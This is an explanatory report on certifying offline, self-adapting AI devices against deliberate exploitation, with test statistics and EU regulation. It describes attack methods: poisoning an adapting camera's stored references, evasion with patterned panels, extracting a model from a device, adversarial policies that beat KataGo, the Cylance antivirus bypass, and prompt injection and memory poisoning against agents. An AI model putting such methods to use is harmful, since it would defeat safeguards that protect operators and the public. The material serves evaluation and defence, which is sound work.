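# Certifying offline AI systems that adapt against deliberate exploitation

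## Offline AI systems that adapt, and who might exploit them

An offline adaptive AI system is a device that runs a machine-learning model without a network connection and keeps adjusting the model, or the data it relies on, in response to what its sensors record. Examples that researchers have built include pressure sensors that correct their own drift, gesture recognisers that adapt to a wearer's changing muscle signals, and small drones that tune their vision to a new site. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a defined product met stated requirements, which lets a buyer rely on someone other than the seller.

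For a device that guards something, resistance to deliberate exploitation matters more than average accuracy. Deliberate exploitation is a person's purposeful attempt to make the system behave to that person's advantage. If fog happens to blind a camera, the failure is an accident, but a driver who waits for fog because the camera then accepts the wrong lorry is exploiting it. Resistance to exploitation is harder to certify in an offline system that adapts than in most products, because the system changes after the laboratory has examined it and then works where its maker cannot observe it.

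### What working offline changes

An offline AI system runs without a network link to its maker, who therefore cannot monitor, patch or recall it remotely while it is in use. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on vision models for microcontrollers (the small, cheap processors inside sensors and appliances), cites privacy, response time and energy as reasons to design systems this way. Other systems are offline because of where they operate. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) deals with machines in the field whose connectivity is absent or intermittent. A machine that connects once a week can receive security patches weekly, but one that never connects keeps its flaws until a technician arrives.

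Unlike the operator of a cloud service, the maker of an offline device cannot log requests, notice when one user submits thousands of slightly different images, block that user or replace the model overnight. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, lists greater maintenance needs among the drawbacks of running AI on the device.

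An offline system gives an attacker physical access, time, and the chance to fail repeatedly without anyone counting the attempts. Someone who buys a second unit of the same device can practise on it at home for months. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that a person with physical access, or with privileged access to the software, can copy the complete model from the device's storage. Even a chip that protects its storage draws power and gives off electromagnetic emissions. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a paper on shielding the accelerator chips that run neural networks in small devices, assumes an attacker who feeds in chosen inputs and records either signal to work out the model's parameters.

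However, offline deployment denies attackers remote entry, and an evaluator should credit it for that. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, ranks attacks through cyber access as the most likely risk to AI-enabled systems. Without a network, an attacker has to reach the device in person, send someone, or tamper with it before delivery, and far fewer people can do that. An attacker can still get in through a service port or a technician's laptop. An attacker also needs only a place in front of the sensor to use camouflage, concealment or deception, which the National Academies warn an adversary can fall back on when strong cyber defences keep it out.

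### Frozen systems and adapting systems

Most AI on small devices does not learn after delivery. Developers train the model on large computers, then load it onto the device to make predictions. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as historically dominant and surveys about 70 works that depart from it.

Models are often frozen as a by-product of engineering. To fit a vision model onto a microcontroller, developers round its numbers to eight-bit integers and fold its normalisation statistics (the averages and spreads the network uses to rescale its internal signals) into neighbouring layers. *FORGE* reports that this folding eliminated a 20-point gain from adaptation, with the standard method recovering nothing on the folded model. A manufacturer's claim that a product adapts therefore needs checking on the delivered device, because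 results from the development computer may not carry over.

The laboratory and field copies of a frozen system are the same, but they differ once the field copy adapts. Adaptation here means any change that a system makes to its weights, statistics or stored references from its own inputs after delivery. Pavan and colleagues state that, as a result, the model that will run on the device does not yet exist when the evaluation takes place.

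Some devices update their model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *A Low-Cost IoT Device for Environmental Monitoring and Embedded Solar Forecasting* (2026) describes a sensor that forecasts solar conditions and updates its weights once a day without a cloud connection. Over a month of validation, its mean daytime error fell by about 35 per cent, from 0.347 to 0.227 volts. The researchers also ran the same inputs through an adapting copy and a frozen copy of the model from five random starting points. The adapting copy had a lower error every time, but by only 0.025 volts on average. Most of the improvement had come from the weather becoming more like the training data, so a falling error in the field is weak evidence of the adaptation's effect.

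A lighter method changes the normalisation statistics and leaves most of the weights as they are. This is a common form of test-time adaptation, which updates a model during use, from unlabelled inputs, to cope with conditions that differ from its training data. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes the simplest version, which replaces the mean and variance stored from training with those of the incoming images. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) applies a more gradual version to a system that reads hand gestures from muscle signals. It blends the old and new statistics and gives the new ones more weight as data accumulate.

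Other products leave the network unchanged and update the stored references that it compares new inputs with. A robot vacuum cleaner that redraws its floor plan does this, and so does the face recognition in a phone. Apple documents two ways Face ID adds to its mathematical description of the owner's face. After a successful match, it may use the new capture for a limited number of further matches. After a near miss, it adds a new capture only if the user immediately enters the passcode, so the change depends on evidence from outside the camera. Apple's fingerprint reader, Touch ID, similarly extends its map of a finger over time. Apple can send updates to an iPhone, so the phone is not an offline deployment, but the face data never leave it and Apple cannot inspect the changed references.

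Language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks step by step and calls on other software, can change through memory. An assistant that runs on a laptop may save notes about its user and its past tasks, then add them to the model's input in later sessions. Like a face template, these notes are stored references, but they are text and can affect more of the system's behavior, because one false note can alter how the agent handles every later task that draws on it. An inspector who compared the model's weights before and after the notes were saved would find no difference.

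Whichever part of a system adapts, something has to determine which inputs may change it. In the devices that Pavan and colleagues survey, an admission condition selects the data that enter a small buffer, and a trigger condition determines when the device learns from the buffer's contents. Devices also differ in how long they keep learning. A voice device may learn its owner's chosen wake word once and then stop, which gives an attacker only a brief opportunity. A pressure sensor that tracks its own drift has to keep learning for its whole working life, so an attacker can try to exploit the process at any point in that time.

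### The gate camera

In an invented example, a camera with no network connection controls the barrier at the entrance to a remote quarry. When a vehicle stops at the barrier, a neural network turns the vehicle's image into a list of numbers, and the device compares that list with stored references for approved vehicles. If one reference is close enough, the barrier opens.

The quarry has low sun and a lot of dust, so the imagined maker designed the camera to adapt in two ways. It updates its normalisation statistics from recent images to compensate for glare and a dirty lens. After a confident match, it also updates the stored reference for that vehicle, so a white pickup that turns brown with dust over a dry month can still get in.

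The intruder in this example wants the barrier to open for a vehicle that is not on the list. A technician would come if the camera broke down, but nobody would come if it kept admitting every listed vehicle and also admitted one unlisted one.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack uses an input crafted to make a model err, without changing the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes how researchers misled a face recogniser with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. To fool the gate camera, an intruder might fix patterned panels to a lorry. The pattern has to work at different angles, in changing light and through dirt, which makes it harder to produce than an altered digital file, but it need not be subtle. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) note that blatant alterations may go unnoticed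 where no human is likely to look at the input, as at an unattended gate.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker crafts data to change what a model learns and so how it later behaves. NIST places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. For an adapting device the two stages overlap, because every input that passes the admission condition is also training data. The National Academies say that adapting in an environment an adversary controls adds to a system's attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can get at it. The intruder at the invented gate might repeatedly present a listed vehicle, or a good imitation of one, with small alterations that still allow a confident match, until the stored reference has moved towards the intruder's own lorry, and the camera has no equivalent of the passcode to interrupt this.

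A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a face recogniser that assigns anyone wearing one special pair of sunglasses to a particular identity. Ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger, so accuracy on them is unchanged and normal testing does not reveal the backdoor. The person who plants it usually needs access before delivery, for instance as a supplier of training images. NIST observes that backdoor attacks require control of both training data and later inputs. Somebody who parks in front of an adapting camera has limited control of both, but cannot tell the camera which vehicle an image shows. Whether this is enough to plant a backdoor has to be tested on the particular product.

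### What the attacker knows

Evaluators also sort attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its architecture and parameters. Under NIST's definition, this attacker also knows the training data, and evaluators assume such complete knowledge to test a system against the worst case. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, perhaps the architecture without the parameters, or the model without its training data. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which at the gate means whether the barrier rises.

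NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only normal use of the system. That ranking suits a cloud service better than an offline device such as a camera on a pole. An attacker can take down the camera, or buy another, and copy the model from it, which allows a white-box attack. Adaptation makes a bought camera somewhat less useful to the attacker, because it lacks what the installed one has learned. Secrecy is a poor defence in any case. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) explains that attackers can train a substitute model, craft an input that fools it, and often find that the same input fools the original.

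Published research helps evaluators with some of these problems more than others. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found that about a third of the attack papers concerned inputs crafted to cause errors, but none of the defence papers addressed them. The review excludes training on the device, so it largely omits the poisoning of systems that adapt.

### Who does what in certification

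Four parties share the work of certification. The scheme owner decides what requirements products must meet, how laboratories examine them, and how long a certificate lasts. The manufacturer applies, states what it wants certified, and supplies the product and its documentation. An independent laboratory examines the product, attacks it if the scheme requires that, and reports its findings. The certification body reviews the report and issues or refuses the certificate. One organisation may hold two of these roles. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, for example, has both run a national scheme and issued certificates under it. The laboratory must be separate from the manufacturer so that buyers don't have to rely on the seller's own claims.

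The manufacturer of the hypothetical camera would have to disclose that the device adapts, and by what rule. The laboratory would have some weeks to test a few units. The certification body would then be certifying cameras that keep changing for years, which is sensible only if the certificate states which changes it allows.

The word "certified" has two meanings here. In machine-learning papers, a certified defence has a mathematical guarantee that a stated class of changes to the input cannot alter the output. Berghoff and colleagues use this sense in their 2021 white paper when they discuss "certified defenses" against adversarial patches, small printed patterns that an attacker places in view of a camera. Their 2020 article uses the official sense when it recommends training data "certified by a trustworthy party". Because of this ambiguity, the imagined maker could truthfully advertise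 a "certifiably robust" camera that no certification body had examined. It is safer to call the mathematical guarantee a robustness proof and to keep "certification" for the official statement. A laboratory may accept a robustness proof as evidence, but the proof covers only the class of changes it names and the model for which it was computed.

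## Why passing a benchmark does not show resistance to exploitation

A benchmark is a standard set of cases for measuring and comparing systems. An acceptance test adds a pass mark, an agreed level that performance on a fixed, representative set of cases must reach. The result estimates how often the system will be wrong on the inputs it normally receives. Someone who wants to exploit the system will instead look for inputs on which it fails.

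### Average error and worst error

The quantity that an acceptance test estimates is the expected error:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\ell(f,x)]$$

Here $f$ is the system, $D$ is a fixed distribution of inputs, such as the vehicles that normally come to a gate, and $x\sim D$ is one random draw from it. The loss $\ell(f,x)$ measures how bad the system's error is on that input. For false admissions at the invented gate camera, the loss is 1 if the barrier opens for an unlisted vehicle and 0 otherwise. The tester can't run all of $D$ through the camera, so they average the loss over a sample. That works if the draws are independent, $D$ matches the conditions at the site, and the camera stays the same from one draw to the next.

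Exploitation depends on the worst error that an attacker can cause:

$$W(f)=\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\,[\ell(f,x(a,c))]$$

The attacker picks an action $a$ from a set $A$ of allowed actions, such as fixing a patterned panel to a lorry. The conditions $c$, such as passing cloud, are outside the attacker's control, and $x(a,c)$ is the resulting image. $W$ is therefore the success rate of the best attack in the set. "Allowed" means that the evaluator considers the action within the attacker's reach. The set must be limited because every camera would fail against an attacker who could do anything, including sawing through the barrier.

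An engineer can lower $R$ by improving the system on common inputs without changing $W$, because $W$ depends only on the attacker's best option.

Both formulas treat the system as fixed. A system that adapts has a state, which includes its current weights, statistics and stored references, and every earlier input may have changed it:

$$s_t=U(s_{t-1},x_t),\qquad W_T=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_T}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_{s_{T-1}},x_T)]$$

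The maker delivers the device in state $s_0$, and the update rule $U$ turns each state and input into the next state. The attacker now chooses a plan $\pi$ from a set $\Pi_T$ of allowed plans, each of which covers up to $T$ inputs and can depend on what the barrier did earlier. The expectation averages over the conditions and the other drivers, whose vehicles also change the state. If the system is frozen, $U$ never changes the state, so the attacker gains nothing by preparing and $W_T = W$. In an adapting system, $W_T$ can grow with $T$ because early visits can put the device in a state where the last one succeeds.

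The search also becomes much larger. With ten ways to present a vehicle and thirty visits, there are $10^{30}$ possible sequences. A laboratory has to search for good plans because it cannot try them all.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose that a laboratory presents the invented gate camera with 3,000 unlisted vehicles, drawn independently from the traffic that the quarry expects, and the barrier never opens. The true false-admission rate $p$ could still be above zero. The chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^{3000}$, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For $n$ trials:

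$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a camera makes no false admissions in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its false-admission rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 trials the bound is about 0.1 per cent, or one false admission per thousand unlisted vehicles. A camera with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would fail at least once in about 95 of every 100 such tests. To support a claim that the rate is at most one in 100,000, the laboratory would need about 300,000 trials without a false admission.

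This is useful evidence that the vehicles the camera always wrongly admits make up no more than about 0.1 per cent of ordinary traffic. But an intruder needs only one such vehicle and can search for it. The simplest method would be to rent a pickup of the same model and colour as a listed one, which requires no machine learning. Such lookalikes may be too rare in the sample to affect the result, and one that gets in once may get in every time.

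A larger sample does not solve the problem. Two cameras could behave identically except that the second opens for any vehicle with a certain striped panel on its side. If no ordinary vehicle carries the panel, both cameras will pass 3,000 trials, or three million, with the same score. They have the same $R$, but the second has a $W$ close to 1.

Adaptation weakens even the claim about ordinary traffic. If the camera keeps adapting during the test, its state changes between the first trial and the last, and the trials are no longer independent. The laboratory can make the bound valid again by restoring the delivered state before each trial, but the bound then applies only to the camera as delivered.

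### KataGo

A system's worst error can be much larger than its average error. The best-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with search, which means it examines possible continuations before choosing a move.

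By ordinary measures, the Go program KataGo is stronger than any human. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a July 2026 exhibition series, but he had a two-stone head start in each game (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin had said beforehand that nobody can currently beat such programs on even terms (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

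Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for KataGo's worst case by training an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of it. The adversary could make only legal moves. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not read the network's weights.

The first attacker used 0.13 per cent of the computation that went into training KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It steered the game into positions where KataGo passed too early and lost on points. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its win rate was about 0.3 per cent.

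They then repeated the training against the patched program. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The earlier bound of 0.3 per cent held only for the first attacker.

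Neither attacker played Go well. KataGo beats professionals and the attackers beat KataGo, yet amateurs could beat both attackers. A single strength rating cannot represent this pattern. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

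KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo now searched far more positions per move.

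Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and found a new attacker that beat each of them:

- **Training on hand-made positions**, which Wu had by then continued for over a year. A new ring attack won 56 per cent of games against a network from May 2024 that searched 65,536 positions per move. A different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, won 91 per cent against a network from December 2023 at 512 positions per move.
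- **Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence.** The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computation, won 81 per cent at 512 positions per move.
- **A different type of network**, the vision transformer, in place of KataGo's convolutional one. It lost 78 per cent of games to a retrained ring attacker at 65,536 positions per move.

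These defences had some value. The new attacker that won 81 per cent of games in the second experiment won only 4 per cent when the defended program searched 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little effort, and that their defences made new attacks harder but did not prevent them.

Results from language models are somewhat more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training a defender together with an attacker that plants malicious instructions in text the defender reads. The defender's resistance on separate tests rose fairly steadily. However, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so it is unclear how well the defender would resist a different one.

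The KataGo figures above are for networks from 2022 to 2024. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the troublesome positions correctly, but that the underlying research problem remains unsolved. KataGo's training page shows that the project moved to transformer networks between July and September 2026. The page's strength ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure ordinary play. The change may not have removed the weakness, given the earlier transformer's losses, although Tseng and colleagues say that a much deeper transformer might do better.

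All these experiments are evidence about $W$, because KataGo's weights stayed fixed while the attacker played. An attacker who could also change the program's state between games would have had more options.

### Cylance

Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that customers were relying on, used a neural network to sort programs into malicious and harmless. In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that, after studying the product, it could make Cylance class malicious files as harmless by changing them in simple ways, without rewriting the malware.

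TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reported that Skylight's method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger set of 384. Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass", according to SC Media. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the success rate in Cylance's own tests as 50 per cent, and says that an attacker would need little effort on either estimate. A 50 per cent success rate is little comfort to the customer if an attacker can easily make another variant and try again. Malware collected before the announcement is unlikely to have included files altered in this way, so a buyer could not have learned of the weakness from a detection rate measured on it.

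Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July and on 21 July issued an automatic patch that added checks against tampering, adjusted the model, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said the flaw was fully fixed, but the CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering.

The patch reached only copies that connected to Cylance's services, so an offline device would have missed it. Cylance said at the time that machine-learning models "require periodic retraining and field servicing". The success rates apply only to versions from before 21 July 2019.

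### The two kinds of test compared

| | Acceptance test | Exploitation test |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inputs | The tester samples them from expected use | The tester acts as an attacker, chooses them, and revises them after each result |
| Attacker's effort | None | The tester sets a budget of time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment |
| Unit of measurement | Errors per ordinary input | Share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, for a stated effort |
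| Meaning of a pass | Average error is probably below the agreed level | Testers with this budget found no attack that met the failure criterion |
| Shelf life | Until the device or its ordinary conditions change | Until the device changes or someone finds a better attack |

A clean acceptance test puts an upper bound on average error. A successful attack puts a lower bound on worst-case error, since the best possible attack must do at least as well. A failed attack puts no upper bound on worst-case error, because another attacker may do better and needs only one route that the defender has left open. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of robustness proofs, describes a long cycle in which researchers build defences against particular attacks and others then get around them.

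For the same reason, a single successful attack can settle an exploitation test that many failed attacks would leave open. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences of language-model agents, optimises its attacks against whatever defence is in place, and treats one success as enough to show that a realistic attacker can break the defence. A certification body may want a less strict rule for a physical device, where an attack that works once in a thousand tries could be tolerable, and the number of attack runs then becomes part of the verdict. In either case the tester has to use a defence-aware attack, one redesigned by someone who knows the defence. Results against an old attack can be misleading, as the patched KataGo's 1,000 wins show.

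A test result should report the attacker's effort because almost any system will fail if the attacker has enough resources. Tseng and colleagues therefore define robustness partly by the computation needed to train a winning attacker. An evaluator of the gate camera would need to measure more than computation, since an intruder also spends money on panels and takes risks by visiting the site.

The result of an exploitation test can go out of date even when the product does not change. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study by a company that sells adversarial testing, acknowledges that such testing is not exhaustive and must be repeated continually.

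### What acceptance tests are still good for

A device that often fails on ordinary inputs is unfit for use even if no one attacks it, and an acceptance test is the cheapest way to find such failures. The test can also expose some attacks. The National Academies note that tests on held-out data (cases kept back from training) can reveal an attack that pushes general performance below the required level, but that testing every possible backdoor trigger is intractable.

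Acceptance tests are also essential for judging defences. A gate camera that never opened the barrier would have a false-admission rate of zero under every attack, but the quarry could not use it. Similarly, if the imagined maker required a closer match before the barrier opens, the camera would keep out many imitations but might also refuse the listed white pickup once it was brown with dust. The laboratory should therefore measure both wrongly refused and wrongly admitted vehicles, before and after any change meant to improve security.

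Wang and colleagues checked whether their patch to KataGo had weakened its ordinary play. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 with it. They describe the two as about equally strong, but both scores are a little further below 500 than chance would usually produce, so the patch probably weakened the program slightly. Most users would accept that loss. In their nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues deliberately gave up some ordinary strength in exchange for robustness, and they needed ordinary games to know how much.

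The ordinary error rate is also the baseline for judging any attack. If 1 per cent of ordinary unlisted vehicles get past a camera, an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time is no better than no attack.

The laboratory can rerun the acceptance test on an adaptive system after a period of simulated use. A lower score would show that adaptation had damaged the camera's general performance, by accident or through crude poisoning. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence of resistance to exploitation, because an intruder could move one stored reference towards one lorry with almost no effect on the average score.

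## What current certification rules require of systems that adapt

Certification rules differ on whether an offline product may change itself after approval and whether someone must test it with attacks before approval. European law and US medical-device rules let a product change itself if the maker describes the changes in advance. Civil aviation has concentrated on models that stop learning before approval. Several of these regimes require products to resist attack, but they mostly let the maker decide how to demonstrate this.

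### The EU AI Act on learning and attacks

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts most of its duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A system is high-risk if it has a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or biometric identification, or if it is part of certain regulated products, for example as a safety component in a lift.

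The EU AI Act does not forbid a product to change itself, and its definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment. Article 15(4), as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system continues to learn in use, the provider must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

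The invented gate camera contains such a loop. If it confidently mistakes a supplier's grey lorry for a listed one, it opens the barrier and updates the stored reference with the wrong lorry's image. This moves the reference closer to the supplier's lorry, so the camera is more likely to repeat the mistake, and each repetition moves the reference closer still.

An intruder could start the same feedback loop on purpose, but Article 15(4) deals with errors and bias and does not mention attackers. The Act also does not define "continue to learn". A device that updates its weights clearly qualifies, but the maker of a camera that only replaces stored references, or of an assistant that only saves notes, could argue that its product does not learn. An evaluator should reject that argument if the stored data affect later decisions, because the loop works the same way.

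Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion attacks, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Because the gate camera also learns from images it admits in use, the sensible reading of "training data" includes whatever drivers show it after delivery, though a maker might take the term to mean only the images it collected beforehand.

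Article 15(5) requires the product to have a certain property but doesn't prescribe a test for it. Article 9, the Act's general testing rule, requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand. A provider could choose a skilled attacker's success rate as its metric, but it could also choose accuracy on a fixed set of cases, which would be an acceptance test. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, but the Act has no equivalent explicit requirement for high-risk systems.

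### Changes that the provider determines in advance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider therefore has to describe both how the system may change and how well it will then work.

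The imagined maker of the gate camera might specify that a stored reference changes only after a match above a stated confidence, that it never moves more than a stated distance from the delivered reference, and that the false-admission rate stays below 0.1 per cent. An update within those limits would need no new assessment. If the maker wrote only that the camera "adapts to local conditions", nobody could tell which changes were permitted.

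Even precise limits may not stop poisoning. An intruder can move a reference towards an unlisted lorry using only permitted updates, each of which follows a confident match and stays within the distance limit. Since one lorry hardly affects the average false-admission rate, the camera can satisfy every limit the maker wrote down and still admit the intruder.

The maker should add a limit on what an attacker can achieve through the permitted changes. Article 43(4) does not expressly require one, but an assessor could still demand it because the maker must explain in the technical documentation how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements, including Article 15(5).

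Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the product's performance after sale, throughout its lifetime, which is difficult for a provider with no link to the device. The Act allows the data to come from the organisations that use the system, so a technician could copy the camera's logs at each service visit. Any poisoning between visits would go unnoticed until the next visit, and perhaps afterwards if the logs record only that the barrier opened for a "listed" vehicle.

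### Who assesses the system, and from when

Under the AI Act, outside assessments are done by notified bodies, which are organisations designated by national authorities. Most providers of Annex III systems do not need one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that within Annex III outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems. It also postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

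| Type of system | Who assesses it | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider may do so if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product names | 2 August 2028 |
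| AI in machinery | Whoever the Machinery Regulation names | Through new machinery requirements, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes | Nobody under the Act | The Act excludes them |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows it, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself.

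Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer may use that option for a high-risk AI system only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. Those requirements include resistance to attack, so manufacturers cannot use the option for these systems until a cybersecurity standard or specification is available.

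The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for older designs. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the cut-off date, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Recital 39 does not address products that change themselves. The natural reading is that the design includes the update rule, so a camera that follows its original rule keeps its design even as its stored references change. On that reading, an older adaptive product could stay on sale for years without any assessment of its resistance to attack.

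The gate camera would probably not be high-risk. It recognises vehicles rather than people, so it is not biometric, and controlling entry to a quarry is not on the Annex III list. It could still be a safety component, which under the Omnibus depends on the purpose the provider sets for it. It would have a safety function if its maker sold it to keep people away from blasting, but not if the maker sold it only to save the cost of a gatekeeper. An intruder would have the same opportunities to exploit it in either case, so a buyer cannot infer from the lack of a high-risk label that exploitation matters little.

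### Machinery that changes itself

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers motorised barriers as machines. It deals with adaptation more directly than the AI Act does. It requires an outside assessor for certain products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. It also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour never act beyond its defined task and movement space, which limits what adaptation can make the machine do, however the model changes.

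Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. This would cover an attacker who made the barrier come down on a car, but not obviously one who made it open for an unlisted lorry, since an open barrier endangers nobody by itself.

The European Union used the Omnibus to take machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime and regulate it mainly through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on resisting attacks. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, manufacturers can meanwhile use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show that their machines meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI, so the cybersecurity standard matters to them too.

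### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard, prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (May 2026), to support Article 15(5). It covers threats specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so an evaluator of an offline device would need further requirements for its service ports and storage. CEN and CENELEC sell the full draft, and a free preview contains its definitions and clause headings. The headings show which tests the draft addresses, but not how demanding those tests are.

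Clause 11, which covers testing, has an early heading called "Life cycle triggers", presumably meaning events that call for new tests. If a camera updates itself after confident matches, an evaluator needs to know whether those updates count as triggers. Retesting after every update would make the camera impossible to deploy, but if no update called for new tests, the testing would cover only the camera's state at delivery.

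The draft has a separate heading for "Poisoning resistance testing". Its definition of data poisoning includes data used during inference, when the model is in operation, and during retrieval, when a system looks up stored information. This is clearer than the AI Act's reference to the training data set. The definition covers both a false note in an assistant's memory and an image that an intruder presents to the gate camera. To match it, a tester would have to poison the device after delivery as well as inspect the maker's original data.

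The draft's section on adversarial testing has parts on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and attacker knowledge. It defines an adversarial example as an input that differs slightly from a typical one. That would leave out many attacks on an unattended gate, where an intruder can use a large striped panel or rent a pickup that looks like a listed one. The draft's definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on specific inputs, so it is a better basis for choosing attacks.

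The result of an evaluation could depend on what it assumes the attacker knows. A provider that tested the gate camera only against a black-box attacker would be assuming that nobody can copy the model from a stolen or bought unit. For an offline product, an evaluator should assume a white-box attacker unless separate hardware tests show that copying the model is impractical.

Clause 11 also covers confidentiality testing, "Model or algorithm exploitation testing", and "Composite and red-team testing". Red-team testers act as attackers and combine whatever methods work. A team testing the gate camera might copy the model from a bought unit, use the copy to design a panel, and use the panel to get poisoned images past the admission condition. Testing the three steps separately might miss this attack, because each step can look harmless on its own.

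The last heading is "Acceptance criteria", the results that count as a pass. A useful criterion for exploitation would state the attacker's budget and the highest tolerable success rate. The draft promises objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate. But if a technique is not reasonably attainable for a product, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. A maker of small processors could reasonably say that some defences need too much memory. A certification body would then have to attack the alternative to find out whether it works.

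The draft opened for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. DIN, the German standards body, accepted public comments until 15 July (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). A later list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, still has the draft under development. The CEN-CENELEC catalogue gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027.

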